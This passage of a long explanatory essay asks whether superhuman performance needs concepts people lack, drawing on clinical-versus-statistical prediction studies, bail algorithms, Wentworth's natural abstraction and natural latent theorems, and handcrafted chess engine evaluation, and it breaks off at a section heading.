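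Goldberg measured accuracy by the correlation between predictions and diagnoses, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. The psychologists averaged 0.28 and the formulas imitating them averaged 0.31. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula was more accurate than the person it imitated. When he built the formulas from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

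An equation known as the lens model explains how an imitation can beat the original:

- psychologist's accuracy = G × Re × Rs + N
- formula's accuracy = G × Re

G measures how well the psychologist's weights agree with the best possible ones. Re is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum. Rs measures how closely the ratings follow the psychologist's own weights, and is 1 when they follow them perfectly. N is any accuracy the psychologist gains from real patterns that a weighted sum cannot express, such as one score mattering only when another is high.

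For the average psychologist, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46 and Rs was 0.77. The formula therefore scores 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31, while the psychologist's own use of the weights scores 0.31 × 0.77, or about 0.24. The extra patterns add about 0.05, for a total of 0.29, which matches the measured 0.28 apart from rounding. Departing from their own weights thus lowered the psychologists' accuracy more than the extra patterns raised it.

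Part of that departure is random error. Goldberg wrote that a clinician "has his days", and boredom, tiredness and distraction lead the same person to judge the same case differently on different occasions. A weighted sum always gives the same answer to the same case. Averaging several people's ratings also reduces random error. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the combined rating scored 0.35, better than the average formula, and a formula that imitated the combined rating scored slightly lower, at 0.33. Averaging helped more than consistent weighting did here, but only because 29 people rated every case.

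The 0.05 runs against the usual picture of machines with secret knowledge, because in this study the people had distinctions that the formula lacked, and the formula still outperformed them. How much those distinctions helped is open to dispute. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, report that across studies the part of clinicians' judgement that a weighted sum misses is unrelated to accuracy. In Goldberg's data, however, its average contribution was positive in six of the seven groups of patients.

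### Why crude weights work

The weights do not even need to be good. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes reviewed five studies in which people had predicted an outcome from numerical cues. For each study, he and his colleague Bernard Corrigan had put the cues on a common scale and drawn 10,000 sets of random weights. They fixed only the sign of each weight, so that, for instance, a better exam result always counted in a student's favour. They also tried equal weights. The table shows each method's accuracy, again as a correlation with the actual outcome. The last column is for weights fitted to some of the real outcomes and tested on others.

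| What people predicted | Average person | Formula imitating the person | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
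| Values of ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Random weights did at least as well as the average person in every study, and equal weights beat both the people and the models that imitated them. Equal weights also beat fitted weights in three studies. Fitted weights pick up accidents of the sample when there are too few cases per cue, and Dawes puts the number needed at 15 or 20. The comparison with human judgement is weakest for the faculty ratings, because the admissions committee's score of 0.19 rests on only 23 students.

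The most surprising result comes from the ellipse experiment, in which each ellipse's value depended on its size, shape and shade, multiplied together in pairs. No weighted sum can express this rule exactly. People practised on the ellipses and were told the true value after each guess, yet the average person's guesses correlated 0.84 with the true values, compared with 0.97 for a plain sum of the three cues.

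Crude weights work because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to correlate. If one person counts cue Y twice as heavily as cue X and another does the reverse, their totals correlate at 0.80 even when the two cues are unrelated. The correlation is higher when the cues tend to rise and fall together, as exam results and grades do. As long as each cue counts in the right direction, most of the benefit comes from choosing the cues and adding them up every time.

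People find it hard to combine different measures. Dawes describes two applicants to graduate school, one with an exam score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. Most judges agree that a high score on one measure should make up for a low score on the other. But few know how widely each measure varies among applicants or how well it predicts success, so they have no sound way to weigh 70 exam points against 0.4 grade points. A formula weighs them the same way for every applicant.

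Such formulas have very short description lengths. Goldberg's earlier formula for the MMPI adds three of the 11 scores, including those for paranoia and schizophrenia, and subtracts two. It scored 0.44, while the best of the 29 psychologists scored 0.39 over all the patients. By the definition used here, the formula was superhuman among those experts, and it fits on one line in terms they all knew.

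### Good cues and a bad overall judgement

A study by Hillel Einhorn (1972) separates seeing a cue from using it. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then untreatable, and rated each on nine features they considered relevant and on overall severity. All the patients later died, and Einhorn compared the ratings with how long each had lived. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to survival, and some tended to be higher for patients who lived longer. Dawes and colleagues report that a statistical formula combining the nine features did predict survival, though only modestly.

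The doctors had evidently seen what mattered in the tissue but failed to reflect it in their overall judgement. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, because they rated how severe the disease looked, which need not track survival exactly. Still, the formula used only their own observations. Dawes and Corrigan drew the general lesson that one must "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". Experts are good at knowing where to look, and Dawes thinks this also explains the strength of chess masters, who examine no more moves than weaker experts but know which ones to examine.

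*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) used a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and human behaviour to check whether such results were typical. On average, formulas and other fixed procedures were about 10% more accurate than people, a modest gain. The procedures were clearly better in 63 studies and about equal in 65, and people were clearly better in only 8. The advantage did not depend much on the task or on how experienced the judges were.

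The studies also differ in what the people knew. Meehl held that a fair comparison gives both sides exactly the same information. Dawes and colleagues found that some of the exceptions in medicine broke this rule. In one, a doctor predicted the survival of critically ill patients more accurately than a scoring system called APACHE-II, but the doctor had examined the patients and taken their histories. A later version of the system did better than such judgements. When people do better than a formula, Dawes and colleagues recommend adding whatever the people noticed to the formula and repeating the comparison.

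### Bail decisions

Bail decisions allow the same kind of comparison, with much higher stakes. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial or hold them in jail. In the United States, this decision is supposed to depend largely on predicting whether the defendant would fail to appear in court or commit another crime if released. A computer can make the same prediction from the charge, the defendant's age and their past record.

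Comparing the algorithm with judges is difficult because nobody sees what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, got around this by using the fact that some New York City judges release many more people than others. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and let the algorithm pick which of them to jail, until it had jailed as many as a strict judge would. Because all of these defendants had in fact gone free, the researchers could see how much crime the algorithm's choices would have prevented.

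The judges made large mistakes. They released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm put in the riskiest 1%, and of those released, 56.3% failed to appear in court and 62.7% were arrested again. Stricter judges drew their extra detainees from the whole range of predicted risk instead of jailing the next riskiest people. The study's simulations suggested that releasing people in order of predicted risk, starting with the lowest, could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9% with no more crime.

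Part of the algorithm's advantage is the consistency that Goldberg found. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, much as Goldberg had done with the psychologists, and concluded in a 2017 working paper that judges treat noise as signal. Mullainathan, one of the researchers, has also written that the same judge treats cases differently from day to day.

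The algorithm, however, added up the results of many small branching rules rather than computing a simple weighted sum. Its full description is therefore long, and in principle it could have drawn a distinction that no judge had. In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) give a reason to doubt that it did. They built checklists for bail decisions with a few familiar items and small whole-number weights, short enough for a judge to apply mentally. The checklists did significantly better than judges, and about as well as a machine-learning model that used all the available information. It therefore seems that a short rule in terms judges already use can capture most of a complicated model's advantage over them in this field.

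### Naming what an algorithm sees in a face

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) looked for what sways judges, including influences nobody had thought of. They trained an algorithm to predict judges' decisions from the defendant's mug shot alone, and it accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in those decisions. What the algorithm had picked up was not explained by race, other demographic facts, or the facial features psychologists had already studied.

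To find out what it was, the researchers had an image generator make realistic faces and gradually change each one to raise or lower the algorithm's estimate of the chance of jail. People who compared pairs of these faces described the difference as "well-groomed". When the researchers removed this feature and repeated the procedure, people noticed a second one, whether the face was heavy. Judges were less likely to jail defendants who looked well-groomed or heavy-faced. Neither ordinary people nor experts had known about these links, even tacitly.

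This is one of the best cases for the view that recombination is enough. An algorithm found a pattern, missed by experts, that linked a familiar fact about a face to a familiar decision, and people already had the words to describe it. The retina studies did not get this far, because ophthalmologists have yet to name everything that the networks pick up.

The procedure favours such an outcome, though, because it can only return differences that people can see and describe. If the algorithm had used a distinction that nobody could put into words, the procedure would not have revealed it. The algorithm also predicted judges' decisions, and their response to grooming may be a bias that makes those decisions worse. The study does not show that knowing about grooming would help anyone predict which defendants will fail to appear.

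### The best experts and the chosen cues

Most of these studies compare a formula with a group of ordinary professionals, and the average professional is easier to beat than the best one. Dawes answers that the best did poorly as well. In Goldberg's study, only 5 of the 29 psychologists beat equal weights, and none beat the fitted weights. Robert Libby (1976) asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They got 74% right on average. The ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities, used alone, got 80%, and only nine officers did better. When a university vice-president told Dawes that his research proved only that he had used poor judges, Dawes replied in effect that nobody had produced better ones.

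Bail research has since found some judges who improve on an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) studied a large American city where judges see an algorithm's recommendation but may override it. On average, overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no more accurate than random ones, but 10% improved on the algorithm.

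Goldberg's result is reversed for these judges. Angelova and colleagues trained a new algorithm to imitate the judges from the information on file, and the best judges did better than it, while the others did worse. They infer that the best judges use information the algorithm lacks, perhaps something they notice in the courtroom. In Goldberg's study, the psychologists and their imitations had the same 11 numbers, so no psychologist could gain this advantage. The best judges are also less easily distracted. After an unrelated defendant on release is arrested for a serious violent crime, weaker judges tend to jail more low-risk people, while the best judges largely ignore the news.

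A formula might overtake the best judges if someone added what those judges notice to its inputs, as Dawes and colleagues recommend, but a person would still have had to notice it first. People also supplied the inputs in nearly every study in this tradition. They chose the nine features of the biopsies and designed the 11 MMPI scores, and the researchers then tested how well different methods combined them. Meehl's rule that both sides should use the same information makes the comparison fair, but it also prevents the studies from testing whether a new distinction would have helped more than better weights. The studies show that experts could get much more out of their own concepts, but not how much could be gained from new ones.

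That second amount could be large. The best weighted sum of the MMPI scores has a correlation of 0.46 with the diagnosis, so it accounts for about 21% of the variation. A dean once dismissed a formula for graduate admissions because it, too, left most of the variation unexplained. Dawes replied that the dean was assuming the rest could be predicted, when much of it may come down to chance. Dawes and colleagues give an example from parole, where the outcome may depend on which old friends a prisoner happens to meet in the first days after release. In such fields a formula can beat the experts and still predict poorly, and nobody can tell whether the remaining errors are due to luck or to a distinction that everyone has missed.

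Chess is a harder test because strong players have had much more chance to get their weights right. Luck plays little part, nothing on the board is hidden, and a professional gets a clear result after every game, whereas a psychologist may never learn whether a diagnosis was right. A formula that divides assets by liabilities outdoes loan officers, but this is weak evidence that better weights on familiar concepts would be enough to beat a world champion.

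## Natural abstractions: the argument that capable learners end up with shared concepts

The studies of clinicians and judges compared ways of combining cues that people had mostly chosen, so they give little idea of which cues a machine would choose for itself. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, who disagrees with Yudkowsky about alien concepts, addresses this with his natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is that if some distinctions are far more useful than others for predicting the world, any learner that becomes good at prediction should end up drawing them, whether it is a child or a neural network. This is a common reason for expecting machines to outperform people by using familiar concepts. Even if the hypothesis is true, machines could still have many concepts that people do not.

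### What survives at a distance

Most of the detail in any part of the world has no effect on anything far away. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, each with its own position and speed, but somebody who wants to know how hard the air pushes on a piston needs only its temperature, its volume and the amount of gas. Wentworth calls such a summary an abstraction. In symbols, f(X) is an abstraction of a chunk of the world X if

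P[Y | X] = P[Y | f(X)] for every Y far away from X

Someone who knows only the summary can therefore predict distant things as well as someone who knows every detail. In the Topos Institute talk *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth adds that people can in practice choose chunks that have small summaries, and that science depends on this being true quite often.

The detail disappears because small errors grow. In an interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth gives the example of a billiard table on which the balls lose no energy. Each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty about a ball's direction, so after about 30 collisions an error of one part in a billion has grown too large for anyone to predict where the balls will be. Their total energy, however, stays the same. Wentworth has proved a general result of this kind, the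 telephone theorem. In a world where things directly affect only their neighbours, information lasts over a long distance only if every step along the way conserves it almost perfectly.

The full hypothesis is that the world contains abstractions that many kinds of learner will converge on, that these are mostly the ones people already use, and that they consist mainly of information that stays relevant at a distance. The telephone theorem supports only the last claim. Wentworth told AXRP that his mathematics did not yet deal explicitly with agents, so at that point the claims about learners needed other evidence.

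Some of the evidence for shared concepts comes from how babies learn words. There are 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit pictures, and a rule for sorting them into apples and non-apples could put each one in either group. Finding the right rule from examples alone would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled pictures, but a baby needs one or two. Babies must therefore have a short list of things a word might mean before they hear it, and their parents must have much the same list. This is good evidence that people share concepts, but weaker evidence that machines would share them, because babies and their parents also share a brain design.

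The theory does not cover mathematics yet. Wentworth admits it can't account for concepts such as the group (a set with an operation that obeys a few simple rules), though he considers it a very natural abstraction.

### Two conditions for a natural latent

A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain what it observes, such as the temperature behind the readings on several pressure gauges. Two people can make exactly the same predictions with different latents. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent, Alice, can be sure that her latent can be expressed in terms of another agent Bob's latents, without knowing what his are.

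Imagine that somebody draws a playing card and writes its colour, red or black, on two slips of paper. They roll a die and add the result to one slip, roll again for the other, and seal the slips in separate envelopes. Let X1 and X2 be the contents of the two envelopes. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation. Once somebody knows Λ, opening one envelope teaches them nothing more about the other: P[X1, X2 | Λ] = P[X1 | Λ] × P[X2 | Λ].
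- Redundancy. Either envelope alone is enough to work out Λ, so that Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2.

The colour meets both conditions. The full contents of the first envelope meet only the mediation condition, because the second envelope doesn't reveal the first die roll. In a gas at equilibrium, temperature is approximately natural over any two regions that are not too close together. Either region is enough to measure the temperature precisely, and given the temperature, the motions of the molecules in one region reveal almost nothing about those in the other.

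Some pairs of observations have no natural latent. Suppose a careless clerk writes the slips, without dice this time, and gets the colour wrong on 5% of them. The two slips now agree about 90% of the time. The card's true colour satisfies the mediation condition, but neither slip is enough to determine it. Alice could organise her predictions around the first slip and Bob around the second, and they would predict the pair equally well. Yet knowing Alice's latent would leave about 0.45 bits of uncertainty about Bob's, which contains only one bit. So two learners can both predict well without having the same concepts.

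### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's if Alice's is natural, Bob's satisfies mediation, and the two agents assign the same probabilities to every possible observation of X1 and X2. This holds even if Bob's latent contains other information.

In the envelope example, if Bob's latent did not determine the colour, someone who knew the latent could open the first envelope, see the colour, and learn something new about the second. Mediation rules this out, so Bob's latent must determine the colour.

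The converse also holds. Bob can use the contents of either envelope as his latent, because each satisfies mediation. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's whichever he chooses, she must be able to compute it from each envelope alone, which is the redundancy condition. It also follows that two natural latents over the same pair determine each other, so they are the same concept under different labels.

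The theorem tolerates small errors. If Bob's latent falls short of mediation by m bits, and each part of the world leaves r bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most m + 2r bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The two results agree unless the bias is within about 0.03 of a half, and on average the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. Here Carol's result is Alice's latent and the bias is Bob's. The flips are independent given the bias, so m is 0, and the bias must leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

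In this example, translation works in only one direction. Somebody who thinks in terms of the coin's bias can tell whether it lands mostly heads, but somebody whose only concept is "mostly heads" can't recover the bias. They would give the next flip about a 75% chance of heads whether the coin lands heads 55% or 95% of the time. Their concept fails mediation because, even given that the coin lands mostly heads, 950 heads in the first batch make a similar number in the second more likely. Similarly, a machine could translate everything people say into its own terms and still have a distinction that they lack.

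### When the machine predicts better or senses more

A system that predicts better than people makes different predictions, so the theorem's assumption of agreement fails in the cases that matter most here. But Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about the variables X1 and X2. A medical system and a doctor might therefore agree about temperature and disagree about who will recover. The theorem would then cover the concept of temperature, where the system predicts no better than the doctor, but not whatever the system uses to predict recovery.

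A lemma in the paper's appendix gives a way to relax the assumption. Let P be the machine's predictions about X1 and X2, Q people's predictions, and δ the divergence D_KL(P‖Q). If the machine is right, δ is the average number of extra bits people would need to record what happens because they relied on Q. Suppose people's concepts meet mediation by their own predictions. By the lemma, they also meet it by the machine's predictions, with an error of at most δ. Putting this into the theorem, for a machine concept that is natural up to a redundancy error of r, gives

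bits of the machine's concept that people's concepts leave open ≤ δ + 2r

A small lead in prediction therefore leaves little room for a natural concept that people's concepts miss, but a large lead leaves plenty. Suppose the colours in the two envelopes always match and the machine knows this, while people think the colours are unrelated and all four combinations are equally likely. Then δ is one bit, which is all the information in the shared colour, so people can lack that concept entirely. Small leads can also add up over many observations, so a lead of 0.01 bits on each of 2,000 coin flips could come to 20 bits, enough to make the limit useless for most concepts.

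The theorem covers only observations that both agents have, so it can't guarantee that people have a counterpart for a concept that a machine forms from radar or another signal they can't sense. Redundancy helps a little, because a natural latent shows up in more than one place. For example, someone who can't see infrared light can still judge an object's temperature by touch. If all the traces are beyond human senses, people need an instrument before they can form the concept, as they did with bacteria.

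Even if both agents had the same senses and made the same predictions, the theorem would have a further weakness. It establishes that one latent is a function of another, but doesn't limit how long the function is. The contents of one envelope count as a latent for Bob, so the theorem only establishes that he could compute Alice's concept from the raw data. Likewise, every distinction a chess engine makes is a function of the pieces on the board. Wentworth and Lorell promise translation only "in principle", and leave the agents to work out which words refer to which natural latents. The theorem can rule out concepts that have no human counterpart, but not concepts whose definitions are too long to use.

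### Existing, learnable and shared concepts

People who rely on the hypothesis may have any of three conclusions in mind:

- AI systems will use the concepts that people already have.
- AI systems will use concepts that people could learn.
- AI systems will share concepts with one another.

The argument that a system limited to today's human vocabulary would lose little depends on the claim that capable systems will use concepts people already have. Wentworth thinks most human concepts are natural. But he also wrote, in an online discussion, that a culture that has never met snow probably has no concept of it, because snow is not a natural abstraction of the data its members have. If somebody takes them to a snowy place, he thinks, they will immediately recognise snow as a kind of thing. Similarly, he expects any unfamiliar concepts that AI systems use to be "the kinds-of-concepts which a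 human is capable of using".

This supports the claim that people could learn a machine's concepts, and it assumes that the machine may have some that people lack. Snow is also an easy case, because anyone who knows ice can understand a one-sentence definition of it. For that culture, snow is closer to an unnamed concept than to a strictly new one. People could also learn a distinction that takes thousands of examples, but a system without it might perform much worse.

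Wentworth makes an exception for really huge hardware, on which an AI system could use concepts that don't fit in a human brain. Such concepts may not need hardware that large. The DNA sequence that trees of one species share is approximately natural over any two of them, because either tree nearly determines it and, once it is known, the peculiarities of one tree's DNA reveal little about those of a distant, unrelated tree. An ordinary computer can store the sequence's hundreds of millions of letters, but nobody can hold them in mind. People manage with the word "oak" and a few visible features. A machine that used the whole sequence could predict things about the tree that the word does not capture.

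AI systems could come to share concepts with one another even if people could not learn any of them. Networks with similar designs and training data might converge on the same alien distinctions. At present, much of their data comes from people, which is a reason to expect them to converge on human concepts instead. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that today's systems are converging on the human-scale world "as filtered through human instruments and theories". If this is right, a system that learns from its own games or experiments could have concepts less like human ones. Such systems may also resemble one another less, because a learner that trains on its own attempts can settle into one of several good strategies and never try the others. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that current networks have similar internal representations, including the work behind the Platonic Representation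 Hypothesis, which a later section examines.

### One set of concepts or several

John Maxwell, a commenter on Wentworth's work, distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. In the *unique* version, people and machines converge on one definitive set of abstractions. In the *useful* version, good abstractions are few enough that an AI system that learns many of them will probably find the ones people use.

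The mathematics supports a unique natural latent only for a given choice of two parts of the world, because a different choice can give a different latent. Wentworth describes a house with an antenna that beams *The Simpsons* in one direction. Information about the episode survives at a distance along that line but not in other directions. A learner's concepts therefore depend on where it looks and what it tries to predict.

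Some old texts class whales as fish, and Wentworth thinks that is still the more useful category for predicting the shape of a whale's body. For predicting its metabolism or genome, "mammal" is far better. Biologists can now read genes, so they have good reason to prefer the evolutionary category. The older category was also natural, but for a narrower set of predictions. A machine with different instruments and goals could likewise regroup familiar things in ways that people have had no reason to try.

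The useful version therefore allows for new concepts even if the stock is limited, because people may not have found everything in it. For most of history nobody had the concepts of entropy or inclusive fitness (an organism's success at passing on its genes, including through relatives), though both are very useful for prediction.

### Whether real learners find them

A natural latent can exist without any learner using it. Wentworth points out that a system could encrypt everything on the way in and decrypt it on the way out without making its outputs worse. He thinks learners tend to find natural abstractions because training favours solutions that still work when the data or the network's internal settings change slightly. Wentworth and Lorell add two reasons. A natural latent contains the least information that can explain the connection between two parts of the world, so it suits a system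 with limited capacity to pass information along. It also contains all the information that appears in both parts, so it suits a system that can't rely on any single input. They present these as intuitions rather than theorems.

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) had already identified this gap in *Natural Abstractions*. They separated the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that redundant information is the right mathematical description of those abstractions. Wentworth's theorems at the time concerned the second claim. The three also found that several of his key claims had no theoretical support, and doubted that his approach was a good way to find out whether learners converge. Almost two years after he announced the project, it had not produced a major empirical test.

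Wentworth accepted part of this criticism. He agreed that he had stated at least one claim too strongly, and that he had for a while assumed, from an intuition he took from physics, that an exact constraint between parts of the world implied a small summary. He now thinks this is arguably false in general, as the DNA example also suggests. The concession matters because only small summaries are sure to fit in a human head. The 2025 theorem partly addresses the criticism because it covers two agents with different models, but it assumes that Bob's latent satisfies the mediation condition and doesn't show that training would produce such a latent.

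*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a May 2026 LessWrong post, proposes a weaker alternative to Wentworth's claim. Learners under similar pressures in similar surroundings should arrive at similar concepts, but the resemblance may depend on some feature of the learners. By analogy, sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to move fast through water, though their ancestors were very different. Octopuses hunt in the same water but have no spine and look nothing like them. Any minds that live under the same physics should find arithmetic and causal structure. If they also live at a similar scale and act in similar surroundings, they should have categories much like solid objects, liquids and tools. If they study the Earth or learn from human data, they should also have concepts such as apples and promises.

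The post's main example is work on image classifiers by Fort and colleagues. Ordinary classifiers agree with people about photographs of apples, but adding a faint pattern of noise can make a classifier label an apple a toaster with high confidence. The researchers trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required the same answer at all of them. Changes that fooled these classifiers were usually ones that people could interpret. For example, one change turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the white of the cloud as snow. Learning the distinctions people make depended on how the researchers built and trained the network, as well as on the photographs.

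One reader replied that the pressures to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently are close to universal, so agents with different senses should still share many concepts. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* accepts that these pressures are widespread, but argues that finding similar concepts in similar systems does not show that the concepts come from the world rather than from the learners. This is a fair objection to most of the evidence from current networks. It matters for superhuman performance because a system that exceeds people may have a different design, different data or different goals, and a resemblance that depends on the learner would then disappear.

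### How long the translation would be

Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about AI to this hypothesis. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he imagines a world in which natural abstraction fails so badly that a faithful translation of a human concept is too long to fit inside the AI system. More realistically, he thinks, the translation would fit but be so long that people would need great precision to give the system the concept they meant. In such a world, he would consider a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable. He gives 10–20% weight to the possibility that Yudkowsky is basically right, and otherwise expects most human concepts to have faithful translations of manageable length.

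Wentworth and Yudkowsky want to know whether people could give a machine goals or instructions, so they focus on translating human concepts into the machine's terms. Whether superhuman performance needs new concepts depends on translating the machine's concepts into human terms, and the two translations can differ greatly in length. Somebody who has the concept of a coin's bias can easily define "mostly heads" as "the bias is above a half", but the bias cannot be defined in terms of "mostly heads". Wentworth could therefore be right on every point against Yudkowsky, and a strong system could still have many concepts that people lack. Yudkowsky later held that human and AI concepts will overlap well for the natural world and less for actions and for the system itself. This brings him closer to Wentworth on electrons and trees, but does not settle what lies outside the overlap.

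### Shah's guess and the many dimensions of concept space

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah uses a similar idea to explain why he expects AI systems to become easier to understand as they improve. A network that makes predictions only about a narrow set of cases can rely on features that work only there, such as an image classifier's detector for "lemon tennis balls". As systems face wider tasks, those features stop working, and features that are useful nearly everywhere replace them. Shah's examples are objects, three-dimensional space, causality, agency and deception. He expected systems to use features broadly similar to people's, though not identical.

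An interviewer asked why systems wouldn't go past human features to better ones. Shah said they eventually would, but would reach the human ones first. He described this as mostly intuition. His argument about narrow tasks is a good reason to expect odd features to disappear, but it doesn't show that human features will replace them, or that the best features for broad tasks are close to the ones people use. Olah's curve has the same peak near human level, and the evidence for that peak is just as weak.

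A reader of one of Shah's posts objected that he was treating abstractions as if they lay along a single line, so that a system improving from worse than human to better than human would have to pass through human concepts. If concepts vary in many ways, a system could match people at prediction using concepts unlike theirs. The reader gave the example of a category close to "bird" that excludes ostriches and includes the platypus. Many such variations exist, and some might predict nearly as well as the original.

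Defenders of Shah's guess answered that the world largely determines which concepts a learner forms. Trees are a recurring pattern on Earth, and even aliens would notice them if they paid attention. The reader accepted this for trees but not for "betrayal", which depends on how human minds work. The defenders replied that early AI systems will have to deal with people, and that doing so requires something like that concept. These answers are convincing for concepts that people already have. They do not address the reader's other point, that nobody would know if the world also contained patterns that are as clear as trees but that people cannot grasp. The fact that people easily find their own concepts natural is therefore poor evidence that there are no others.

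The reader also proposed a test. If machine concepts are only cruder versions of human ones, a network should make the kinds of mistake that small children make. Different mistakes from a network of about the same ability would suggest that more than one set of concepts can work at that level. The examples they discussed were mixed. One network called a dark, shiny stone a sea lion, which is an error a person could understand, but the errors that faint noise produces look like nothing a child would do. Shah's side attributed the stranger mistakes to narrow training, arguing that concepts that fail outside one collection of photographs are bad concepts. That explanation should apply less as systems learn from wider data, and it would not explain strange concepts in a system that plays a whole game better than any person.

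## Chess engines: human-written evaluation with search against learned evaluation

Chess engines play whole games better than any person, and the engine Stockfish offers an unusually direct test of why. From August 2020 to August 2023, it contained two evaluation functions. Programmers had written one from named concepts such as king safety, and the other was a neural network trained on examples. Users could turn off the network and keep the rest of the program, including its search. If familiar concepts are enough for superhuman play, the handcrafted version should beat people, and how much weaker it is than the learned version gives an idea of what a machine loses by using only those concepts.

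### How engines overtook people with familiar concepts

Deep Blue used special hardware to examine huge numbers of positions and scored them with rules designed by people. Other engines kept to this approach for the next decade and pulled further ahead of people, as Tang, Davulcu and colleagues recount in *PAWN* (2026), a study of what chess pieces are worth.

In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue passed up the chance to win a pawn and improved the placing of its pieces instead. Kasparov could not believe that such a program had chosen the move and hinted that a person had stepped in, though he later wrote that he had been wrong. Klein (2022) points out in *Neural Networks for Chess* that even other engines of 1997 could find the move. A move in the first game had also puzzled Kasparov's team, who thought the machine had foreseen checkmate at least 20 moves ahead. According to Feng-hsiung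 Hsu, one of Deep Blue's developers, a bug caused that move. A move that baffles a world champion is therefore weak evidence of a new concept, and the same caution applies to AlphaGo's 37th move.

Stockfish relied on a handcrafted evaluation alone up to version 11. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, describe it as a sum of 13 terms:

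E(s) = c₁(s) + c₂(s) + … + c₁₃(s)

Here s is the position and each c is the score for one concept. *Material* adds up the values of the pieces. *Imbalance* raises the score for certain combinations of pieces, especially the bishop pair. *Winnable* lowers the score in endings that are hard to win, such as queen against rook. *King safety* covers weak squares near the king, the pawns that shelter it and the opponent's attacking chances. Other terms cover mobility, threats, space, passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop) and the placing of each kind of piece. All 13 terms count equally in the sum because the programmers set the weights inside the terms, such as how much a rook gains from a file with no pawns on it.

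Each term has a middlegame value, m, and an endgame value, e. The engine blends them as p × m + (1 − p) × e, where p falls from 1 towards 0 as pieces leave the board. The table gives an example with four terms, using invented values in hundredths of a pawn from White's perspective.

| Term | Middlegame value | Endgame value | Blend at p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material (White has an extra pawn) | +100 | +120 | +105 |
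| Passed pawns | +10 | +60 | +22.5 |
| Mobility | −30 | −10 | −25 |
| King safety | −90 | 0 | −67.5 |
| Total | −10 | +170 | +35 |

White is about a third of a pawn ahead. If the players exchange pieces until p is 0.5, the same values give White +80. No term rewards trading pieces when the engine has an extra pawn and an exposed king, but an engine that looks a few moves ahead will tend to trade because the resulting positions score higher.

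Stockfish applies the evaluation at the ends of the lines it examines and works backwards, assuming that each side picks the move best for itself. It also skips lines that cannot affect the choice. Suppose one move guarantees White +0.3, and Black has a reply to a second move that leaves White at −0.5. The engine can drop the second move without examining Black's other replies. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, describe further shortcuts, such as examining unpromising moves less deeply. They note that with unlimited time the search would still find the best play. Such an engine would need no concepts beyond the rules, because it could follow every line to checkmate or a draw.

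When time is limited, search helps by replacing positions that are hard to judge with ones that are easy to judge. Klein's example is a standard sacrifice in which White gives up a bishop on h7 to draw out the enemy king. Before the sacrifice, material is equal and White has at most a little more space, so the evaluation terms add up to only a small advantage. A search finds that every defence ends in checkmate or a large loss of material, and even a crude evaluation can score those outcomes correctly.

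Search can't make up for a poor evaluation when the consequences are too far away. In 2008, the engine Rybka had more material than the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura in a position almost completely blocked by pawns. Rybka misjudged the position, eventually made a bad move to avoid a draw, and lost. Klein writes that people were for a long time better than engines at evaluating positions and worse at searching, especially where nobody can calculate a clear advantage. Such positions are a likely place to find any useful distinctions that people have and engines lacked, or that engines now have and people lack.

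### A network in place of the terms

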